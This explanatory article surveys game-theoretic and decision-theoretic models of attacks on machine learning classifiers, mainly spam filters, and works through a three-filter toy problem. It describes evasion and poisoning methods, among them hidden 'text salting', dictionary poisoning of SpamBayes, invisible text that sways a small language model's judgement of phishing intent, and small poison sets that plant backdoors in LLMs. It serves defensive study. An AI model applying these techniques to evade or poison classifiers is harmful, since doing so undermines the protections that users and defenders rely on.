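# Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Models of Attacks on Machine Learning

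## Attacks on learning systems and the two ways of modelling the attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners learn from past examples to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. People whose mail or payments these systems block have a reason to alter what they send or to tamper with the training examples. The designers of these systems therefore have to anticipate what those people will do.

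The defender builds or runs the learning system, and the attacker manipulates its data for gain. By a convention common in this literature, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he". A game-theoretic model specifies what each side wants and looks for a pair of choices from which neither side would depart. A decision-theoretic model advises only the defender and treats the attack as an uncertain event to which she assigns probabilities. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described the filtering of malicious data as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and most later work has followed them, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020).

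### Why attacks upset ordinary learning

A learning system works on new cases because they resemble the old ones. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, state the condition as the i.i.d. assumption: the training data and the data that the system meets later are independent draws from one and the same distribution. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, split this into two equalities. Let $X$ stand for the features of a message, such as the words in it, and $Y$ for its class, legitimate or malicious. Without an attack, the training distribution $p_{tr}$ and the distribution in use $p_{ts}$ agree on both:

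$$p_{tr}(Y)=p_{ts}(Y), \qquad p_{tr}(X\mid Y)=p_{ts}(X\mid Y).$$

A spammer who rewords his messages breaks the second equality for malicious mail but not for legitimate mail. If he also sends more messages, he breaks the first equality.

A small change by an attacker can do a lot of damage. Rios Insua and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that weighs each word separately, on a public collection of emails. They then added a single "good word" to the spam, meaning a word common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. The 50% figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, but the direction is clear enough. A defender who had tested the filter in the usual way, on held-out mail from the original collection, would have expected 88.6%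 accuracy.

Data can also drift for innocent reasons, as when customers change their habits, but in an attack the drift depends on the defence. If the designer trains a new filter, the spammer studies it and changes the mail again. Biggio and colleagues describe this as an arms race, and argue that the designer should simulate likely attacks before deploying the system, since she cannot infer them from the data she already has. To simulate an attack, she needs a model of the attacker.

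### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes an input after training, so that the system misjudges it. Traditional email filters, for example, score a message by how much of its wording is typical of spam, so senders dilute it with harmless text that the recipient never sees, which security firms call text salting. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes more than a million salted phishing emails in a campaign that began in April. The visible text offered expiring reward points or gift cards. The hidden text consisted of random stories and project notes, full of words like "puppy", "rhythm" and "book", which the senders shrank to nothing or pushed thousands of pixels off the screen. Barracuda sells email protection and counted the messages that its own researchers detected, so the figure measures attempts, not successes.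 *VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) confirms that hidden text and obfuscated words have got spam past text-based filters, and proposes a filter that works from the email as it appears on screen.

Real attackers often evade detection by simple means. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images to mislead it. None of the makers seems to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

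A poisoning attack changes the training data, so that the system learns the wrong thing. The classic demonstration is also about spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter that gives every word $w$ a raw spam score

$$P_S(w)=\frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w)+r_H(w)},$$

where $r_S(w)$ is the fraction of the spam in the training set that contains $w$, and $r_H(w)$ is the same fraction for the legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails stuffed with ordinary words. The victim's system correctly labels them as spam and trains on them, and the ordinary words become suspect.

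Suppose that a training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and that an everyday word occurs in 100 of the legitimate ones and 10 of the spam. The word's spam score is about 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that all contain the word raises the score to about 0.52. Nelson and colleagues put a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words into each attack email, and found that adding 101 of them to a training set of 10,000 messages made the filter lose so much legitimate mail that most users would do better without it. Those emails equal only about 1% of the training set by number, but they contain far more text than that suggests. With 204 of them, the dictionary attack contained seven times as many words and other tokens as the entire original set.

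Zhou and colleagues consider poisoning harder than evasion because the attacker must get his material into the training data. Attackers have still attempted it on a large scale. Vassilev and colleagues list several efforts, around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier. A larger training set does not necessarily weaken the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets that grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, stayed nearly the same.

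### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much knowledge they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, design and settings. Rios Insua and colleagues built a small neural network that correctly read 99% of a standard set of handwritten digits. They then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's weights to determine which way to change each pixel slightly, and accuracy dropped to 62%. In one example, the network read a 7 where any person would still see a 2.

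In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge of the system, though he may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, considers a spammer who does not know which features of an email the filter uses. Depending on his guess, he may add irrelevant words to mislead a filter that extracts keywords, junk tags to mislead one that counts formatting tags, or a hidden friendly sentence to mislead a language model that judges the message's intent. In a test with a small language model, a short piece of invisible text changed the model's verdict on a phishing email's intent from neutral to positive.

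Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For instance, the attacker may know what data the defender used to train her classifier but have no access to the classifier itself.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and justify studying white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. Rios Insua and colleagues instead think that grey-box attacks are the most common in security, and that perfect knowledge is rare except among insiders. They also match each level of access to a type of game. In the white-box game, the attacker sees the defence before he moves. In the black-box game, neither side sees the other's move before choosing. In the grey-box game, the attacker sees the defender's move but not certain private information she holds. The match is only approximate for black-box attacks. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a spammer can send test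 messages through a filter until he has a fair idea of what it lets through. After enough probing, he has in effect seen the defence before he attacks.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by his goal, his knowledge and his capability. In the formal theory, his goal becomes a utility, his knowledge determines what he can take into account when he chooses, and his capability determines the set of attacks $a$ open to him. The defender likewise has a set of possible defences $d$.

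**Utility** is a number that expresses how much a party values an outcome. The defender's utility, when she picks $d$, he picks $a$ and the outcome is $s$, is

$$u_D(d,a,s).$$

The attacker has his own utility function, $u_A(d,a,s)$. Many machine learning papers use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and so minimise loss instead of maximising utility.

**Expected utility** is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

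$$\psi_D(d,a)=\sum_s u_D(d,a,s)\,p_D(s\mid d,a).$$

If a delivered message is worth 10 to a spammer, a blocked one is worth nothing, and the filter blocks four messages in five, the expected utility of sending a message is 2. The subscript on $p_D$ indicates that these are the defender's probabilities, which may differ from the attacker's.

A **best response** is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player does. The attacker's best response to a defence $d$ is

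$$a^*(d)=\arg\max_a\,\psi_A(d,a),$$

where "arg max" stands for the action at which the expression is largest.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies $(d^*,a^*)$, each a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by a change of its own:

$$\psi_D(d^*,a^*)\ge\psi_D(d,a^*)\ \text{for all } d,\qquad \psi_A(d^*,a^*)\ge\psi_A(d^*,a)\ \text{for all } a.$$

It is the standard solution when the two sides choose without sight of each other's choice.

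In a **Stackelberg game** one side, the leader, commits first, and the other side, the follower, sees the choice and responds. A defender who leads works backwards from the response:

$$d_{game}=\arg\max_d\,\psi_D(d,a^*(d)).$$

As a leader, the defender compares her defences knowing that the attacker will respond to whichever one she chooses, whereas at a Nash equilibrium she compares them all against the same fixed attack.

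The second model is often the natural one for evasion. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) makes the learner the leader because the attacks come after the classifier is in place. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same order, with the decision-maker moving first and her opponent then choosing the disturbance that hurts her most within set limits. Zhou and colleagues also review models with the roles reversed, in which the attacker leads and the defender adapts her classifier to what she has observed.

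### Solving for both sides, or for one

The defender must compute $a^*(d)$ before she can compute $d_{game}$, so she needs the attacker's utilities and probabilities as well as her own. The game-theoretic model takes these as given, usually as common knowledge, and solves both players' problems together to find a choice for each.

The decision-theoretic model answers only the defender's question. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it as taking the side of one agent and using only her beliefs and knowledge. She does not claim to know what he will do. She assigns a probability $p_D(a\mid d)$ to each attack he might make if she chooses $d$, and then picks the defence with the highest expected utility over all of them:

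$$d_{dec}=\arg\max_d\,\sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d).$$

This formula differs from the Stackelberg leader's only in that a probability distribution over possible attacks replaces the single computed response. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial classification* that a defender who knew the attacker's preferences and beliefs would give probability 1 to the attack he was going to make and 0 to every other. For a defender who moves first, the game with known payoffs is therefore the special case of this model in which she has no uncertainty about the attacker.

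The analysis then depends on how $p_D(a\mid d)$ is estimated. Conventional risk analysis uses past frequencies, which work well for floods and equipment failures. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out that this one-sided approach cannot represent an intelligent opponent's strategic thinking. An attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the weakest point in the defences, so the probability has to depend on $d$. Most decision-theoretic work in this field, under the name of adversarial risk analysis, therefore derives it from a model of the attacker's own decision.

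### A toy problem with three filters

A small invented example helps compare the two approaches. A defender chooses a lenient, medium or strict spam filter. A spammer sees her choice and then sends his spam either plain or disguised. The defender wants to keep her loss low, counting both the spam that gets in and the legitimate mail that the filter blocks. Disguised spam is worth more to the spammer than plain spam, but disguising it costs him $c$.

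| Filter | Her loss if the spam is plain | Her loss if the spam is disguised | Value of disguise to him, before the cost $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Strict | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The lenient filter gives the defender the smallest loss against plain spam and the largest against disguised spam. With the strict filter she loses 6 whatever the spammer does, mostly in lost legitimate mail. Their interests conflict but are not exactly opposed, because under the lenient filter disguise adds 8 to her loss and gains him only $5-c$.

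The numbers are made up for illustration. For simplicity, the table gives her expected losses directly, so no chance remains once both have moved. He will disguise his spam whenever the value in the last column exceeds $c$. She knows every number in the table but not $c$, which depends on his business and can change without her noticing. Barracuda reports that generative AI now lets senders produce endless, varied filler text for free, which would lower $c$ for a real spammer. Her best choice of filter depends on what she assumes about $c$.

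## The attack as a game with known payoffs

If both sides know $c$ and all the other payoffs, the defender can work out what the spammer will do under each filter. This is quick in the toy problem, but a real filter uses thousands of words, and the spammer can change any of them. To make the problem manageable, some researchers limit the number of moves, and others restrict the form of the classifier or the payoffs.

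### One move each

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, let the two sides take turns. The defender starts by training a naive Bayes filter as if all the data were clean. The filter scores a message $x$ by its log odds of being spam,

$$L(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})},$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature, for instance whether a certain word occurs. It blocks the message if $L(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to let spam in.

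The attacker moves next. He knows the filter, and pays $W(x,x')$ to turn his message $x$ into $x'$. For each message that the filter would block, he finds the cheapest version that gets through:

$$\min_{x'}\,W(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x')\le t.$$

He sends this version if it costs him less than he gains from delivery, and the original otherwise. The search is a form of the knapsack problem. Each possible change has a cost and lowers the score by some amount, and he wants to lower the score enough at the lowest total cost. Dalvi and colleagues solve it by rounding the scores to whole numbers and building up the solution one feature at a time.

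Then the defender best-responds. She can run the attacker's calculation herself, so for any message $x'$ that arrives she can work out which spam messages he would have turned into it. If $A(x)$ is the message he sends in place of $x$, the probability that a piece of spam reaches her in the form $x'$ is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

She uses this in place of the old $P(x'\mid\text{spam})$ and changes nothing else, since legitimate senders do not alter their mail. A message that falls just below the threshold because it contains a few words strongly associated with legitimate mail is now suspect. If a message looks like spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, it is now probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it before sending it.

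Dalvi and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium, though they proved that one exists in a special case where every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. To find it, both players would need to know the probability of every possible message. The number of strategies is also enormous. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways of sorting them into spam and legitimate mail, so three features allow 256 filters. An equilibrium strategy also assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues thought highly unrealistic for spammers.

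They tested the one-step version on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered message was worth 20 to the simulated spammer, so he could add up to 20 words at a cost of 1 each, add up to 200 characters at 0.1 each, or swap up to 20 words for synonyms before the changes outweighed the gain. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

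| Attack | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that anticipates him |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

By adding at most 20 well-chosen words to each message, the spammer got all his spam past the ordinary filter. The filter that anticipated him missed about as much spam as the ordinary one misses when messages are not altered, and it blocked at most one legitimate message. These are large gains, but the simulated spammer followed exactly the procedure and faced exactly the costs that the defence had assumed, so the experiment measures the benefit of anticipating an attacker when the defender's model of him is correct.

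Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that no real attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. The best defence can depend on how much the attacker knows. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies a classifier that may decline to answer some queries. If the attacker already knows the boundary between the two classes, the defender does best to decline queries close to it. If he doesn't, declining those queries is the worst thing she can do, because he learns from each refusal that the boundary is near and can find it by binary search.

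Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, allowing the spammer only to add words. He added the most innocent words he could find, the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam, and he switched to others. Once he stopped using the first words, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and he returned to them. The two sides never settled, and the defender's average utility oscillated between two values. The oscillation would end if the defender could find an equilibrium.

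### The defender commits first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the search for an equilibrium manageable by restricting the defender to linear classifiers. She chooses a vector of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the filter marks a message $x$ as spam if its score $w^\top x$ is positive. Her opponent sees $w$ and changes each message $x_i$ in a sample of $n$ messages to $\dot x_i$. With all messages weighted equally, the two sides' costs are

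$$\theta_D(w,\dot x)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_D(w^\top\dot x_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

$$\theta_A(w,\dot x)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_A(w^\top\dot x_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2.$$

The loss $\ell_D$ penalises the defender for misjudging a message whose true class is $y_i$, and the term with $\rho_D$ penalises large weights, the usual way to limit overfitting. The loss $\ell_A$ penalises the attacker when the filter gives his messages high scores. The term with $\rho_A$ penalises him for altering them, so $\rho_A$ corresponds to $c$ in the toy problem. His objective need not be the reverse of hers, since a fraudster, for example, wants money and does not care how many legitimate messages the filter loses.

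The defender's problem has two levels, one inside the other:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot x\in R(w)}\theta_D(w,\dot x),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{\dot x}\theta_A(w,\dot x).$$

The set $R(w)$ contains his best responses to $w$. Usually there is only one. If there are several, the maximum means she assumes he picks the one that hurts her most.

Problems of this kind are hard in general, but Brückner and Scheffer found a case that reduces to one level. If $\ell_A$ is smooth and convex (it curves upwards or is straight) and he can move the features freely, then his best response shifts each message along the direction of the weights:

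$$\dot x_i=x_i+\tau_i w.$$

One number $\tau_i$ for each message then describes everything the spammer does, and the defender can add the equation for $\tau_i$ to her own problem as a constraint. In the simplest version, the spammer's loss is the score, so every $\tau_i$ equals $-1/\rho_A$ and every score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$. A filter that relies heavily on a few telling words has large weights, so the spammer can lower its scores a lot with little effort. Training on clean data does not account for this drop in score.

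They trained each filter on 400 old emails and tested it on later mail in date order. They used four collections, the largest with about 170,000 messages that an email provider had gathered between 2007 and 2010, and split the later mail in each into 20 blocks. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged mail that is really spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 69 blocks and significantly worse in 6. Compared with a version built on the assumption that the spammer wanted to do as much harm as possible, as in adversarial training, it did better in 48 blocks and worse in 9. At least on this mail, modeling what the spammer wanted worked better than assuming the worst.

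However, a defender can easily misjudge what the attacker wants. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing email that the sender rewords to get past the filter while keeping its meaning. The sender's loss in the model is then 0.869, but sending a string of random letters instead lowers it to 0.443. An attacker who cares only about evasion would therefore send gibberish, and a defender who trained against him would be training on emails that nobody sends. The paper instead allows only changes that keep the message similar to the original, and the resulting filter did better on average than one trained against an unrestricted attacker. The defender must still decide how much similarity to require. She could estimate this from pairs of original and altered messages, but she will rarely have a spammer's original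 drafts.

Two other recent papers extend the mathematics of the Stackelberg model. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the case in which both sides have squared losses and the attacker wants the model to predict a particular number for each item. Earlier methods could already find the global optimum in this case, but the new algorithm needs much less computation. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the Stackelberg game as a special case of a broader theory about predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. The model's weights are the leader's move, and the resulting data distribution is the follower's best response.

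### Both sides choose at once

Email providers do not publish their filters, so *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) keeps the two cost functions but lets each side choose without seeing the other's choice, and looks for a Nash equilibrium.

Playing the equilibrium strategy makes sense only if both sides move simultaneously, know both cost functions and all the available options, and minimise their own costs. There must also be exactly one equilibrium. If there are two, the defender may prepare for one while the attacker plays the other, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for either side.

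An equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. The losses must be convex and twice differentiable, the penalties must curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and each side's set of options must be closed, bounded and convex. To guarantee that there is only one, Brückner and colleagues also require that $\ell_D$ and $\ell_A$ have the same curvature at every score, that the cost of altering one message does not depend on what happens to the others (or that both sides give each message the same weight), and that the product $\rho_D\rho_A$ is large enough. For logistic regression with equally weighted messages, the last condition is simply

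$$\rho_D\,\rho_A\ge 1.$$

If the spammer can alter his mail easily, $\rho_A$ is small, and the defender needs a large $\rho_D$ to compensate. A large $\rho_D$ keeps her from relying too much on any single word.

Brückner and Scheffer (2009) published an earlier version of the theorem in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The new conditions are sufficient but apparently stricter than necessary. When Brückner and colleagues started their solvers from different random points, the runs reached the same equilibrium even when the product $\rho_D\rho_A$ fell short of the required value by a factor of four. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

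Their experiments compared the Nash filter with ordinary logistic regression. On the email provider's messages, logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 without tampering and 0.912 when a simulated spammer played his equilibrium strategy. The Nash filter scored almost the same in both cases, 0.924 and 0.925. It therefore scored 0.033 lower than logistic regression without an attack and 0.013 higher under attack. A defender who cared about the average F-measure would choose the Nash filter only if she thought an attack was at least about 70% likely. On the mailing-list messages, it lost only 0.003 without an attack and gained 0.018 under one.

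In the test on later mail from the same four collections, the Nash version of logistic regression beat the ordinary one in 59 blocks and lost in 5. It also won 57 to 5 against a worst-case filter built for a spammer who can delete up to 25 words from every message. The advantage over ordinary classifiers shrank as the training set grew. It nearly disappeared on a collection that spanned only three months, probably because the mail had little time to change. Real mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters, so it is unclear from these results how much of the gain comes from predicting spammers correctly and how much from a filter that is more cautious in general.

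The attacker's cost of alteration, $\rho_A$, was the hardest number to estimate. Brückner and colleagues looked for the value that worked best on somewhat newer mail. The choice made almost no difference there, but it did matter on the later test mail. They concluded that $\rho_A$ is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the changed mail or other knowledge of the attacker, and fixed it at one value for each method. The model assumes that both sides know $\rho_A$, although the researchers could not measure it themselves.

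*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attacks on image classifiers when the attacker sees the defender's choice of model first and when he does not. The defender uses either an ordinary model or one hardened against attack, and the attacker chooses which kind to prepare his attack on. On CIFAR10, a collection of small images, both choose the hardened model at the Nash equilibrium. The attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and the attacker does no better if he sees the defender's choice first. On the larger ImageNet collection, the equilibrium is mixed, with the defender using the ordinary model about 22% of the time, and the attack lowers accuracy by 36 points.

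### A classifier built around the attacker's reward

The prediction games fix the form of the classifier in advance. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, instead let the defender choose any rule for classifying a finite set of behaviours as attacks or normal use. With probability $p$ she faces an attacker, who picks a behaviour $v$ to maximise his payoff. Otherwise she faces an ordinary user, who picks $v$ with a known probability $P_N(v)$. The attacker gains $R(v)$ whether or not she catches him, and loses $\delta$ if she does. Her payoff against an attacker is the negative of his, and she loses $\phi$ for each false alarm.

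In equilibrium, she can do no better than to set a threshold on $R(v)$ and flag everything at or above it. With 20 possible behaviours, this reduces her choice from over a million classifiers to 21 thresholds. The resulting boundary is based on what an attack is worth to the attacker, whereas ordinary training, such as logistic regression, would base it on what past attacks looked like.

She has to choose the threshold at random, because he would stay just below any fixed one. If the possible rewards in increasing order are $r_1,r_2,\dots$, then within the range that she uses, she sets the threshold at $r_i$ with probability

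$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the attacker loses 10 if he is caught, and can choose between an attack worth 3 and the next larger one, worth 5. Under the formula, the defender is 20 percentage points more likely to catch the larger attack. This raises his expected loss by 2, which equals the extra gain, so he has no reason to prefer either attack.

He in turn imitates ordinary users, but only among the behaviours that pay best. Wherever detection is possible but not certain, he chooses $v$ with probability

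$$\alpha(v)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{\phi}{\delta}\,P_N(v).$$

Rearranging gives $p\,\alpha(v)\,\delta=(1-p)\,P_N(v)\,\phi$. The left side is her expected gain from flagging $v$, and the right side is her expected loss from false alarms. He attacks just often enough to make the two equal.

Dritsoula and colleagues also show that both players have the same best responses here as in a certain zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. A defender who plays her equilibrium strategy can therefore expect at least her equilibrium payoff, whatever the attacker does. The Nash prediction game gives no such guarantee against an attacker who departs from the equilibrium. But the guarantee depends on the payoffs assumed in this game. As they point out, the model suits a malicious app that has already made money by the time the store removes it, but not a spam filter that blocks the message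 before anyone reads it, because the spammer then gets no reward.

### What the defender gets from the game

A defender who can specify the attacker's options, costs and gains can predict his behaviour by solving a game, even before she has seen an attack. Brückner and colleagues gave all senders the same costs and let them rewrite legitimate mail as freely as spam. At the equilibrium for the email provider's data, the senders added about 22 words to the average spam message and removed 31, but changed fewer than two words in the average legitimate one. This difference was not built into the model as an assumption about honest senders. It arose because they gain nothing by changing mail that the filter already lets through.

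In some games, a few cost thresholds determine the prediction. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes a game between an attacker who can poison a model that many vehicles train together and a defender who can pay for protection. If an attack costs more than it would earn against an unprotected system, the attacker doesn't attack and the defender doesn't buy protection. If an attack is profitable even against a protected system, the attacker attacks, and the defender buys protection as long as it costs less than the damage it prevents. If the attack cost is between these two levels and protection is cheap enough, one side would gain by switching from any pair of fixed choices, so both must randomise.

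The solution is also stable. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and a Stackelberg leader has already accounted for the follower's response to each of her options. A forecast of the attack may not be stable, because the defender could assign high probability to an attack that would no longer benefit the attacker once he had seen the filter she built against it.

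All of this is easy to see in the toy problem. Suppose both sides know that disguise costs the spammer $c=5.5$. It is worth at most 5 to him, so he never uses it. The defender compares her losses against plain spam, which are 2, 3 and 6, and picks the lenient filter with a loss of 2. The same reasoning gives her best choice for any other cost:

| Cost of disguise $c$ | Filters under which he disguises | Her best filter | Her loss |
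|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | None | Lenient | 2 |
| Between 4 and 5 | Lenient | Medium | 3 |
| Between 1 and 4 | Lenient and medium | Strict | 6 |
| Below 1 | All three | Strict | 6 |

The order of moves also affects her loss. At $c=4.5$, when she moves first, she commits to the medium filter, he sends plain spam, and she loses 3. If they chose simultaneously, no pair of fixed choices would be stable. She would respond to plain spam with the lenient filter, he would respond to that with disguise, she would switch to the strict filter, and he would return to plain spam. The good words came and went in a similar way in the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues. The only equilibrium is mixed: she uses the lenient and medium filters half the time each, he disguises a quarter of his spam, and she loses 4 on average, which is 1 more than when she moves first.

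Now suppose she is sure that $c=5.5$, but the true cost is 4.5, perhaps because free filler text has lowered the cost of disguise. She chooses the lenient filter and expects to lose 2. Disguise is worth 5 to him under that filter, so he uses it, and she loses 10. She would have lost 3 with the medium filter. She could have seen from the table that 5.5 is close to the boundary at 5, but a game with known payoffs cannot represent the probability that $c$ is below 5.

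## The attack as an uncertain event that the defender forecasts

A defender who doesn't know what an attack costs the attacker can use adversarial risk analysis (ARA) to estimate how likely an attack is from the costs that are plausible. Chance's *Adversarial Risk Analysis* compares the opponent in classical game theory to Mr. Spock, who can calculate almost without limit. The attacker in ARA also calculates, but the defender is unsure exactly what the attacker wants and believes.

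The idea of putting probabilities on an opponent's moves is older than ARA. Kadane and Larkey proposed it in 1982, as did Raiffa, and game theorists including Harsanyi and Myerson criticised it. According to Banks and colleagues, these early proposals lacked a formal method for finding the probabilities, which ARA provides.

### From the attacker's problem to a forecast

When the defender moves first and the attacker sees her choice $d$ before he responds, she begins by writing down his decision problem: what he wants, what he knows and which attacks he can carry out. If she knew his utilities and probabilities, she could compute his best response $a^*(d)$, as in the game.

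Since she does not know $u_A$ and $p_A$, she replaces them with random versions, $U_A$ and $P_A$. Their joint distribution $F$ expresses which utilities and beliefs she considers plausible for him, and how plausible. His expected utility is then random as well:

$$\Psi_A(d,a)=\sum_s U_A(d,a,s)\,P_A(s\mid d,a).$$

The probability of an attack is the probability that it turns out to be his best one:

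$$p_D(a\mid d)=\Pr\nolimits_F\!\left[a=\arg\max_{x}\Psi_A(d,x)\right].$$

In most problems she has to estimate this by simulation. She draws $K$ pairs of utilities and probabilities from $F$, solves his problem for each pair to get a best attack $a^*_k(d)$, and counts how often each attack comes out best:

$$\hat p_D(a\mid d)=\frac{\#\{k: a^*_k(d)=a\}}{K}.$$

She repeats this for every defence she is considering, then picks the one with the highest expected utility under these attack probabilities.

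Each simulated attacker makes the best choice for his own payoffs and beliefs, so the attacks vary only because the defender doesn't know which simulated attacker resembles the real one. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 0.016. More draws would reduce this error but would not correct a mistake in $F$.

A single model of the attacker's payoffs gives the defender $p_D(a\mid d)$ for every defence, including those no attacker has faced, and keeps these probabilities consistent with each other. If she guessed them directly, she would need a separate guess for each defence.

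Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. She doesn't know what will happen once both sides have moved, what the attacker's utilities, beliefs and resources are, or how he makes decisions. The formulas above deal with the first two and assume that he maximises expected utility. If she doubts that, she can make a forecast for each way he might decide, and weight each forecast by how likely she thinks he is to decide that way.

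### The toy problem with an uncertain cost

Suppose the defender in the toy problem is no longer sure of the spammer's cost of disguise, $c$. She thinks it is equally likely to be any value between 3 and 8. The average is 5.5, the same value for which she chose the lenient filter when she was sure of $c$.

Under the lenient filter, disguise is worth 5 to the spammer, so he uses it if $c$ is below 5. Two-fifths of the range lies below 5, so the probability of disguise is 0.4. Under the medium filter, disguise is worth 4, and the probability is 0.2. Under the strict filter, it is worth only 1, which is less than the lowest cost she considers possible, so the probability is 0. Simulation would give similar answers. If she drew costs of 3.6, 4.7, 5.9, 6.4 and 7.8, the spammer would disguise his mail in two of the five cases under the lenient filter, one under the medium filter and none under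 the strict filter.

Her expected losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{lenient:}\quad & 0.6\times 2+0.4\times 10=5.2,\\
\text{medium:}\quad & 0.8\times 3+0.2\times 7=3.8,\\
\text{strict:}\quad & 6,
\end{aligned}$$

and she chooses the medium filter. Replacing the uncertain cost with its average would have led her to the lenient filter, which has an expected loss 1.4 higher.

The table shows her loss for each filter and each range of the true cost.

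| True cost $c$ | Her probability | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The medium filter is the best of the three only if $c$ is between 4 and 5, which she considers fairly unlikely. She chooses it because its loss is never more than 1 above that of the best filter, whereas the lenient filter's loss can be 7 above.

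The forecast can still lead her to the wrong filter. If $c$ is actually 3.5, the spammer disguises his mail under the medium filter and she loses 7, when she would have lost only 6 with the strict filter. A single loss of 7 wouldn't prove that the forecast was bad, since she gave costs below 4 a probability of 0.2. But if cheap filler text has permanently lowered the cost to 3.5, she will keep losing 1 more than necessary until she revises her forecast.

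Small errors in the forecast don't change her choice here. She would still choose the medium filter if the whole range were as much as 2.75 lower or about 1.4 higher. If she kept the average at 5.5 and narrowed the range, the lenient filter would become the better choice only once she knew $c$ to within about 0.67 either way.

The defender can also easily include doubts about how the spammer decides. Suppose she thinks there is a one in four chance that he disguises everything out of habit. The probability of disguise then rises to 0.55 under the lenient filter and 0.4 under the medium one. The expected losses become 6.4 and 4.6, and the medium filter is still best.

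### A filter that considers what the message used to be

Naveiro and colleagues used ARA to build a new version of Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter. In the toy problem, the defender chooses a filter before the spam arrives, but here she has already received a message and must decide whether to block it. She therefore uses her forecast of how a spammer would alter messages to infer what this one may have looked like before it was altered.

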